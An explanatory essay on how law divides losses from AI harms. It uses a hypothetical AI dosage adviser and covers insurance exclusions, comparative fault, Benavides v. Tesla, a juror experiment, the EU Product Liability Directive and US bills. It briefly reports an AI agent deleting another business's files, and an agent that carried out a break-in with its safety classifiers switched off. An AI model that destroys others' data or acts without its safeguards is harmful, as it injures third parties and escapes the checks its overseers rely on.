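An indemnity is worth no more than the vendor can pay, so the law firm Honigman asks what a vendor's indemnity is worth without adequate insurance. If a software vendor has promised to cover a $100,000 claim but has only $30,000 and no insurance, the promise is worth at most $30,000.

For years, ordinary business insurance policies covered many AI losses because they did not mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI", and insurers are now ending it, as they did with hacking losses about twenty years ago (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (models that create content such as text, images or code).

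Carrier Management (2026) describes three versions of an AI exclusion for general liability policies. The first excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work. A software firm's policy with the first version probably would not cover the overdose. The doctor's malpractice insurance is a separate kind of policy. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including cover for professional errors.

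It is unclear how widely insurers have adopted these exclusions. A July 2026 article in Carrier Management reported that an official at Verisk, ISO's parent company, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force and no replacement cover from insurers under ordinary state regulation. A month later, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over claims. Competition may also slow the spread of exclusions. A lawyer quoted in the July article thinks some insurers may instead cover AI risks for a higher premium, because broad exclusions could make their policies less attractive.

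Insurers have good reason to be cautious because, as Lyons observes, AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of identical claims. If an insurer covers 1,000 services, each with a 4% annual chance of a $100,000 loss, and the risks are independent, it can expect about 40 claims a year, or $4 million, and set its premiums accordingly. If all the services use one model and share one flaw, it might have no claims for many years and then 1,000 at once, for $100 million. Buiten and colleagues prefer strict liability for rare failures that harm many people together, because a court would struggle to estimate how likely the failure was and how likely it should have been. The risks for which they most favour strict liability are therefore among the hardest to insure.

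The insurance exclusions will affect rich and poor companies differently. A rich developer without insurance has more of its own money at stake and so more reason to run tests. One large claim could bankrupt a software firm with few assets whatever its insurance excludes, and if the firm has no insurance, the patient has nobody else to collect from.

### Does liability slow down useful AI?

The usual objection to heavier liability is that it keeps beneficial products off the market. This is a valid objection to charging each company the whole loss without a refund, which shut down an adviser worth $12,000 to its users. It can also apply when the companies together pay no more than the actual loss. Buiten and colleagues observe that AI is often safer than the human work it replaces, and that its makers may not receive all the benefits it brings to society.

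Suppose the adviser is worth $8,000 a year to the doctors who pay for it and spares patients $5,000 a year in injuries from the doctors' own mistakes. It is worth $13,000 to society and costs $10,000. But if the companies bear the full $10,000 and can charge only $8,000, they will shut it down. Under negligence, their costs are $6,000, so they will keep it running.

That is a reason to support useful services, though not necessarily through liability law. The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, quoted by Buiten and colleagues, argues that shielding companies from paying for the harm they cause amounts to subsidising dangerous activities. A grant of $2,000 a year would keep this adviser open without weakening the companies' incentive to prevent injuries. A shield from liability would also help advisers that prevent no injuries. But legislators have to find money for a grant, while the cost of a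 shield falls on patients and doesn't appear in any budget.

Liability can also encourage innovation. It gives companies a reason to invent safer designs, and it may reassure buyers who would otherwise delay using AI because they expect companies to neglect safety. A doctor who knows that the developer will pay for faults in the model may be more willing to try the adviser. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* accepts that joint and several liability might slow deployment but argues that better safety measures and insurance would justify the delay. In the care example, whether the delay is justified depends on how the adviser compares with a doctor working alone. If doctors working alone would cause $15,000 of injuries a year, even a careless launch with $12,000 of expected injuries is better than no launch, and each year spent waiting for the tests and the filter adds $3,000 of expected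 injuries.

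## How courts divide a loss

Suppose the patient sues the developer, the software firm and the doctor, and a jury finds all three negligent. It puts 40% of the fault on the developer, 40% on the software firm and 20% on the doctor. The choice of liability rule makes little difference to what each finally pays if all three can pay, but it makes a large difference if one of them is bankrupt.

### Who bears a missing share

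Under several liability, the patient collects $40,000 from the developer, $40,000 from the software firm and $20,000 from the doctor. Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the whole $100,000 from any one of them, perhaps the doctor because the doctor is insured. The doctor can then recover $40,000 from each company through a claim for contribution. The final shares are the same as under several liability, but the doctor must first pay the full $100,000 and bear the trouble and risk of a second claim.

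If the software firm is bankrupt, the patient receives $60,000 under several liability and bears the other $40,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient still receives $100,000, and one or both of the other defendants must absorb the firm's share. If a defendant who pays the patient in full can reclaim only the other defendant's own share, the patient's choice of whom to pursue decides who covers for the firm. A developer that pays would reclaim $20,000 from the doctor and bear $80,000, while a doctor who pays would reclaim $40,000 from the developer and bear $60,000.

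Courts and legislatures often avoid that result by dividing the missing share among the parties who can pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a 1983 California appeal in which two solvent parties, with shares of 10% and 40%, had to cover the shares of insolvent ones. The court refused to split the shortfall equally and scaled the two shares up proportionally, to 20% and 80%. By the same method, the developer would pay $66,667 and the doctor $33,333.

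Some states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it bears most of the fault, for instance at least 51%. In the dosing case nobody reaches 51%, so the patient is no better off than under several liability. If the developer and the software firm were a single company, that company would bear 80% of the fault and owe the full $100,000. The more companies share the work of building an AI service, the less likely any one of them is to reach such a threshold.

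The table shows who bears the $100,000 when the software firm can pay nothing.

| Rule | Developer | Doctor | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several, developer pays first | $80,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, doctor pays first | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, missing share spread in proportion | $66,667 | $33,333 | $0 |
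| Joint and several only at 51% or more | $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Critics of joint and several liability usually object that a defendant with 1% of the fault can end up paying the share of one with 98%. Somebody has to bear the missing $40,000, however. The doctor could fairly object to covering a software company's debts, but the patient, who did nothing wrong, has a stronger objection to bearing the loss.

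### When the patient is partly at fault

The patient's objection is weaker if the patient was careless too. Suppose the patient gave the doctor the wrong body weight, and the jury assigns 10% of the fault to the patient, 36% to each company and 18% to the doctor. Under comparative fault, the court deducts the patient's 10% and awards $90,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which a few American states still use, a victim with any fault receives nothing.

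Many states use a threshold between these extremes. Under a 50% bar, a victim with half the fault or more receives nothing. Under a 51% bar, only a victim with more than half the fault receives nothing. A patient who was 49% at fault would receive $51,000 under either rule. At 50%, the patient would receive nothing under the 50% bar but $50,000 under the 51% bar.

A careless victim may also have to bear part of a bankrupt defendant's share. In another Californian case, *Ambriz v. Kress*, the court divided an insolvent defendant's share between the driver who was suing, who was 20% at fault, and a remaining defendant, who was 10% at fault, so the driver bore two-thirds of it. If a court did the same here, the patient, the developer and the doctor would bear the $36,000 that the software firm could not pay in the ratio 10 to 36 to 18. The patient would bear another $5,625 and receive $84,375.

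### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided fault between the maker of an automated system and its user. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

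The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (Marquette University Law School, 2025) explains that the jury put the other 67% on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla had to pay $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owes compensation only for its own share, as under several liability. The plaintiffs' only compensation for the other $86 million or so is whatever McGee paid to settle. Under joint and several liability, they could have sought that money from Tesla too, less a credit for the settlement.

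The same percentages would have led to a very different result if McGee had been the one injured. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. Marquette University Law School notes that a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing in most states. Under a pure comparative rule, that driver would collect a third of his loss.

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three technologies: limits on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Business groups supporting Tesla dispute this in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They say none of the three was customary in 2019, and McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. They add that extra braking could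 have made cars stop for hazards that did not exist, causing other collisions.

The jury gave McGee two-thirds of the fault, so his recklessness does not by itself contradict the verdict. The point about industry custom is more serious but may not be decisive. Under the Florida statute that the brief quotes, courts judge a design by the scientific and technical knowledge of its time, and carmakers may have known how to build a driver-monitoring camera before most of them fitted one.

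Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the appeal was pending in July 2026. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general asked the court that month to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. The attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia joined the brief.

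The division of fault also affects that calculation. The $200 million award would exceed a limit of three times Tesla's own share, about $128 million, but would be well within a limit of three times the plaintiffs' whole loss, $387 million.

Jurors can divide fault based only on the evidence they see, and Tesla held much of the evidence in this case. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but their forensic expert recovered it. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Without that data, the jury might well have assigned McGee a larger share of the fault.

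### Answering for somebody else's fault

If a hospital employed the doctor in the dosing case, it would normally have to pay the doctor's 20% in full, even in a state with several liability, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. If the jury also found the hospital careless, for example because it gave doctors no time to check doses, the court might add the hospital's own share to the doctor's.

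When a court adds an employee's share of fault to the employer's, the total can pass the threshold for joint and several liability. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court combined these into 64%, which exceeded the state's 60% threshold and made the employer jointly and severally liable.

Some legal scholars want companies to answer for their AI systems as they do for their employees. Under that rule, if jurors thought the dosage adviser itself was partly to blame, the software firm would bear the adviser's whole share. A company is unlikely to avoid liability by treating its software as a separate wrongdoer. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

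*Mobley v. Workday* applies the law of agency to Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, to pursue a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling only let the claim go forward, although Hilbert writes that the company "was held liable". In May 2025 the court allowed the age-discrimination part to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

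If the theory succeeds, a supplier that takes over a decision for its customer can share the customer's legal duties. The theory fits the dosage adviser poorly because the doctor made the final decision. It would fit better if the doctor had delegated the decision to software that sent prescriptions straight to the pharmacy. Hilbert also doubts how far agency law can apply up the supply chain. The software firm may be the doctor's agent, but the developer may never have dealt with the doctor.

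### Reaching the companies upstream

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a victim's family could pursue a claim against a company further up the supply chain. A mother sued both Google and the company that ran a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot, died by suicide. In 2025 the court kept Google in the case because the complaint alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. Hilbert points out that Google had no direct part in deploying the chatbot.

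At that stage, a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The court did not have to decide what Google knew or how much of the fault was Google's, and it probably never will, because the parties told it in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle. The ruling still gives some guidance on the dosing case. A developer that licensed its model after its own tests had shown errors with this drug would be in a weak position to argue that only the software firm dealt with doctors.

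California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, raises the question of the developer's own care more directly. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. Hilbert describes what appears to be the same break-in, in which an agent carried out roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days with its safety classifiers switched off so that its operator could measure its raw capability.

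The suit is only weeks old. OpenAI was testing its own models, so there is no separate deployer to share the fault. The state is also not suing for a share of a private loss, as an injured customer would. But if the court decides what safeguards a careful developer should have had, people who later sue other developers for negligence could rely on its reasoning.

### When nobody can prove the shares

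Sometimes a victim cannot show which company's product caused the injury. From the 1940s to 1971, American companies sold DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage. Some daughters of women who had taken it developed cancer years later, when it was often impossible to find out who had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed them to sue the makers of a substantial part of the supply. Under this rule, called market-share liability, each maker would pay according to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

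Suppose the software firm sends each doctor's question to one of three models and keeps no record of which model answered. If the models handle 50%, 30% and 20% of the questions, a split by market share would have their developers pay $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000. This works well if the models are equally dangerous, as pills made to the same formula were. But if the most popular model gets one dose in 1,000 wrong and the other two get one in 100 wrong, it causes only about 9% of the errors, yet its developer pays half the damages. A court could weight the market shares by error rate if it knew the rates, but requiring the software firm to keep a log would be simpler.

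Market-share liability also addresses a different problem from the one in the main dosing case, where everybody knows whose model and whose adviser were involved and the difficulty is to say how much each contributed. Besides Superfund, Hilbert suggests the American vaccine compensation programme and the nuclear industry's insurance pool as templates for that situation.

Superfund makes several kinds of party strictly liable for cleaning up a polluted site, including its owners, its operators and companies that arranged to dump waste there. The law is harsher than Hilbert's description of liability for shares suggests, because courts usually start from joint and several liability. A party that wants to pay less than the full cost has to prove that its part of the harm can be separated from the rest.

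In 2009, the US Supreme Court accepted a trial judge's calculation that two railway companies owed 9% of the cost of cleaning up a polluted site. The railways had owned 19% of the site's area and leased that land to the polluting business for 45% of the time it operated, and chemicals spilled on their land accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. The judge multiplied the three figures to get roughly 6%, then raised the result by half to allow for error.

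Under an AI version of Superfund, a developer would usually owe the whole $100,000 for an overdose that required three lapses, because it could not separate its part of the harm. It would then have to seek contribution from the software firm and the doctor. The patient would collect without proving anyone's share, which is the main attraction. The main drawback is that a company with a very small part in the service could face the full claim.

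The vaccine programme pays compensation from a fund financed by a tax on every dose. It presumes that a vaccine caused certain injuries unless there is evidence of another cause. According to Hilbert, about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine was responsible. He also cites compensation for radiation exposure, which claimants can receive if the exposure is judged as likely as not to have caused the harm.

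A similar AI fund might presume causation whenever a patient takes a dose that an AI tool recommended and soon shows signs of an overdose. That seems workable for a limited list of medical injuries. Such a list would be much harder to write for a general model, whose mistakes can harm people in ways nobody anticipated.

Nuclear operators must take part in pooled insurance, so compensation for victims of a serious accident does not depend on one company's finances. A similar pool would suit harms caused by a flaw that many AI services share. Regulators can easily list nuclear operators, but for an AI pool they would have to decide whether to include every software firm that builds on a model or only the few developers that train the largest ones.

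Hilbert presents such pools as a complement to liability for fault. A fund could pay the patient promptly and then pursue a developer that had hidden its test results.

### Blame that the AI cannot bear

Courts that do divide a loss by fault depend on jurors to produce the percentages, and jurors may blame the AI system itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tests what happens to that blame when the law rules it out. The researchers recruited 199 American adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and asked each to judge two of four invented cases. Every case involved a loss of $100,000, a victim, a user and a company that had both developed and deployed the AI system:

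- **Fake kidnapping:** a fan shared imitations of an influencer's voice, and a swindler used one to extort money from her husband.
- **Weight-loss plan:** a man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet and a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel, and the system later reproduced parts of it for strangers.
- **Data loss:** an AI agent that was supposed to speed up a restaurant's website deleted another business's files.

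The participants first learned to look for three elements of legal fault: a lack of care, a harm that would probably not have happened otherwise, and a harm of a foreseeable kind. They then divided the fault in three phases, starting with a division among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. In the second phase, the researchers told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and they divided it again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result as they made a final division.

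About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. They did so much more often when the company had contributed to the harm, as in the manuscript and data-loss cases, than when it had not. People who attributed planning or feelings to the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the experiment. Some participants treated the AI as acting on its own, while others blamed it but said the company should have trained it better.

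When participants could no longer blame the AI, they seldom shifted all of its share of the blame to the company. In 71 of the 97 judgments where they had blamed the AI (73%), they shifted some of that share to the victim or the user. Only the victim received more blame in 23 of these judgments, only the user in 31, and both in 17.

Part of this movement is only arithmetic. Three participants each first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them then gave the AI's 15% to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12%, 47% and 41%, which counts towards the 73% although their balance did not change. The third ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell even though there was more fault to distribute. On a loss of $100,000, this would cut the victim's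 award from $90,000 to $75,000. After allowing for proportional increases, the researchers found that blame had shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

The 73% figure is alarming only if the company should bear all the blame that jurors assign to its AI. Someone who thinks the AI's share should disappear would use the 27% figure. Even that figure may partly reflect jurors changing their minds, because no group repeated the task with the AI still available to blame. But it is hard to see why removing the AI should make a company look less careless than before.

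The results also suggest that jurors' rankings are more dependable than their percentages. Participants had said whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. In the second phase, when one party met more of these conditions than another, it received at least as much of the fault in 84% of comparisons. When two parties met the same conditions, their shares were within ten percentage points in only 37% of comparisons. So jurors in the dosing case might agree that the developer was more at fault than the doctor but have little basis for choosing 40% over 51%. Under a 51% threshold, the developer could pay $40,000 if assigned 40% of the fault and $100,000 if assigned 51%.

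Learning about such thresholds changed few verdicts. The final division crossed a threshold in 10 of 258 judgments by participants taught one, and in 3 of 131 judgments in the comparison group. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect alone, but taken together they made a finding that favoured the victim about 4 percentage points more likely (uncertainty range 0.3 to 7.6 points).

The few participants who moved a share across a threshold did not mention money. One cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming that the company had assured the user the data would be safe, which was not in the case description. Real juries may respond more strongly. The study cites Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put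 more than half the fault on a victim in states with a 51% bar than in states without one. But they compared different states, so something other than the rule may explain the difference.

Researchers have proposed joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, but only for harms that cannot be divided. Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability but already make a similar exception for some environmental harms. Under the proposal, if blame shifted from the AI to a user with no money, the victim could still collect that user's share from the company. The proposal would not help if blame shifted to the victim, because the court would deduct the victim's share before deciding who pays.

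Despite its careful design, the experiment has limits as evidence about real trials. Participants read a paragraph about each case and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other. Many participants' initial judgments were also far from the threshold they later learned about. Only 23% of the relevant judgments were close enough to test contributory negligence properly, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of that rule.

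The four cases also treat the developer and the deployer as one company. The researchers reason that two companies can settle their shares by contract, so tort law need not divide the fault between them. That is reasonable while both can pay. If the deployer is bankrupt and liability is several, the patient's compensation depends on how the jury divides the companies' 80%. If the jury assigns 40% to each, the patient recovers $60,000 from the developer and the doctor. If it assigns 60% to the deployer and 20% to the developer, the patient recovers only $40,000.

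## Laws and bills that place the loss first on the developer

If a patient is owed $100,000, liability is several, and a bankrupt software firm has 40% of the fault, the patient loses $40,000. Lawmakers can prevent this by making every company that built the product jointly and severally liable. The European Union does this for defective products of all kinds. Some American bills would apply a version of the idea to AI, usually starting with the developer, but Colorado divides damages by fault.

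### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, but a product counts as new if an update changes it substantially.

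Liability under the directive is strict. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on the doctor's computer or over the internet. Information does not count as a product, so a dosing table in an e-book would fall outside the directive. The software firm might argue that a wrong dose is only information, but that argument seems weak because the adviser generated the dose, and the directive's preamble describes software as "capable of causing damage through its execution".

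A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, including lapses of concentration, and whether it keeps learning after it is sold. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The software firm therefore could not rely on a notice telling doctors to verify every dose, because it should have expected that a busy doctor might fail to check.

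Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves, so a job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected would have to rely on another law.

### Who owes the patient under the directive

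In the dosing case, the software firm is the manufacturer of the adviser and the developer's model is a component. If a defect in the model made the adviser defective, both companies are liable, even though the software firm did not train the model. Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the full $100,000 from either. If either company is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

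The doctor manufactured nothing, so the patient could sue the doctor only under national law, normally for negligence. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm, such as the doctor's carelessness, cannot reduce what the companies owe the patient, although the patient's own carelessness can. If a jury found the doctor 20% at fault, the patient's claim against the companies would stay the same.

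As the maker of a component, the developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the adviser's design or the software firm's instructions. Suppose again that the model reads body weights as kilograms while many doctors enter pounds. The developer would argue that the firm should have designed its form to convert the units, and the firm would argue that a safe model would prompt the doctor to specify the unit. If the court agrees with the developer, the software firm alone owes the $100,000.

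The directive leaves the division of the loss between the companies to national law. No contract can limit the patient's claim, but the directive does not expressly forbid a large developer from capping what it owes its business customers. If the software firm pays the patient $100,000 and its contract lets it reclaim only $10,000 from the developer, it may have to bear the other $90,000. The directive also lets a small company that supplies software as a component agree with its customer that the customer will not reclaim anything from it, which would help a start-up selling a model to a large medical company.

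If every liable company is insolvent, a member state may compensate the patient from a fund, "preferably not funded by public revenue", but it does not have to create one.

### When a modification creates a new manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they do not, the change must meet two conditions:

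- It alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

In the dosing case, this rule matters mainly to the developer, because the software firm is the manufacturer of the adviser either way. Suppose the firm introduced the error when it retrained the model on medical records. If the developer had no part in the retraining, it can defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it supplied the model. If the developer authorised the retraining, a substantial modification counts as within its control, and it loses that defence. A developer that sells a retraining service to medical companies therefore takes on more risk than one that simply does not prevent retraining.

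### How the directive makes proof easier

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several steps:

1. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the developer's tests of the model on this drug.
2. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such an injury, or obviously malfunctioned.
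3. If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that the defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The companies can rebut each presumption. A recommendation of a hundred times the normal dose would probably count as an obvious malfunction. A dose 20% too high probably would not, so the patient would need the companies' records. According to the preamble, people bringing claims over an AI system need not explain its specific characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. A developer that hid its test results would be worse off than under ordinary negligence law, because refusing to produce them would count against it.

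A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the developer itself knew, so a developer that missed a defect because it skipped a routine test could not use the defence. Member states may remove the defence. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 countries by the law firm Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will keep it for most products.

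### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late, though at least five have passed theirs. By August 2026, Reed Smith had counted three: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, adds Slovakia. The German parliament passed its act in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

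In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still had only draft laws. As of August, Reed Smith had found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if parliament passes it late.

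The national laws should be nearly identical, because the directive forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient except where it says they may. But Reed Smith points out that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the last presumption, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's carelessness with an AI system had caused harm. The Commission withdrew it in early 2025, leaving the Product Liability Directive as the main EU-wide route to compensation for harm from AI. A claim against the doctor or over discrimination by a hiring tool therefore still depends largely on each country's own rules of proof.

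### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, S. 2937, has been before the US Senate since 29 September 2025. It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The bill would let injured people, as well as state and federal attorneys general, sue in federal court. A developer would be liable on any of four grounds:

- **Careless design:** it failed to take reasonable care in designing the system, which includes choosing the training data and testing.
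- **Inadequate warnings:** it failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- **Broken promise:** the system did not do what the developer had expressly guaranteed.
- **Dangerous defect:** the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse.

Only the last ground expressly imposes strict liability. For a careless design, the patient would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". In the dosing case, the alternative might be an upper limit on doses. The court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident, without evidence of the particular fault.

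A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended purpose. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, as long as the developer was a party, was within the court's jurisdiction and could pay a likely judgment. If the developer could not be sued or was insolvent, the deployer could be liable in its place. The deployer could then seek to recover the money from the developer, although a claim against an insolvent developer may be worthless.

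This arrangement protects the patient if the developer goes bankrupt, but the loss then falls on a deployer who may have done nothing wrong. The US Senate bill defines "deployer" so broadly that it could include the doctor. If both companies were bankrupt, the doctor might owe $100,000 for a flaw in software that no doctor could have inspected.

The software firm would struggle to use the exit for deployers because it is probably also a developer of the adviser, so the patient could sue it on all four grounds. The exit would be more useful to a company that offers the developer's system unchanged, or to the doctor, who used the adviser as intended. The patient could probably still sue the doctor for malpractice under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

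The table illustrates how the two texts might apply to the dosing case if both the model and the adviser were defective.

| | Product Liability Directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | liable | liable |
| Software firm | liable, including for the model's flaw | probably liable as developer of the adviser |
| Doctor | liable only under national law | dismissed if a developer is in the case and can pay |
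| If the software firm is bankrupt | developer owes $100,000 | developer owes $100,000, or perhaps only its own portion |
| If both companies are bankrupt | doctor liable only under national law | doctor may owe $100,000 |

The bill's wording leaves the developer's portion uncertain. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable", but only for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". A court might reason that the harm from an overdose can't be divided, so the developer caused all of it and owes $100,000, or it might limit the developer to the 40% share a jury assigned to it.

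The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a deployer's rights against the developer or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm that the system caused. Courts would decide whether a cap at a year's fees is unreasonable. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports objections that the bill might stifle innovation and that its standards are too vague. It also questions the fairness of letting people sue over harms that occurred before the law existed.

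### Two model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two bills in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The first, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat the most capable general models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, or that control a model capable of causing deaths or serious injuries if it ran without meaningful human control.

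Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable for a defective model if their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm (close enough to it for the law to hold them liable). To divide the loss among them, a court would consider:

- how far each contributed to the model's capabilities or to the way it was deployed;
- how far each one's decisions contributed to the defect;
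- how much each knew or could find out about the model's risks;
- how close each one's actions were to the harm.

The bill does not assign weights to these factors, and they conflict in the dosing case. The developer's knowledge of the hidden test results would increase its share, while the doctor's closeness to the patient would increase the doctor's. A jury would have almost as much freedom to divide responsibility as it has under ordinary comparative fault.

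The list of what makes a model defective is more precise. It covers pre-release testing, safety procedures and human control. A model can still be defective if it has a control that people cannot realistically use, so the developer could not defend itself by citing the doctor's power to reject a dose if doctors had no time to check. Companies would also have to keep test results and incident reports for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

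The second bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose strict liability without requiring proof of a defect. It would apply only to catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, at least 500 people with substantial injuries or illness, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion in property damage. Only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run and control a model powerful enough to cause such harm would be liable. Deployers, users, cloud companies and universities would be exempt unless they belong to the same group as the developer, though victims could still sue them under other laws.

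A single overdose would not qualify, but the bill adds up deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over twelve months. Suppose each adviser built on the model gives 40 patients a year a wrong dose that causes substantial injury. Twelve advisers would injure 480 patients, and the bill would not apply. A thirteenth would raise the total to 520 and make the developer strictly liable. This would be a strange result, because one software firm's patients would have a right to compensation without proof of a defect only if enough of another firm's patients were also injured.

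The institute justifies the second bill by comparing frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives. Common-law courts have long imposed strict liability for those activities because care cannot eliminate the danger. The comparison fits the use of a model to help make a biological weapon better than it fits most other uses. Strict liability may deter less than the institute hopes, because a catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns and the bill does not require insurance.

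### Vermont's bill and the SAFE AI Act

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), or H.792, resembles the AI LEAD Act but leaves out strict liability. As introduced by Representative Priestley and 17 colleagues, the bill would make a developer liable only for failing to take reasonable care with the design, the warnings or an express guarantee. A product would be presumed not defective if its developer had tested it, reduced and disclosed its foreseeable risks, and published a data sheet about it. A developer that hid its test results could not use this presumption.

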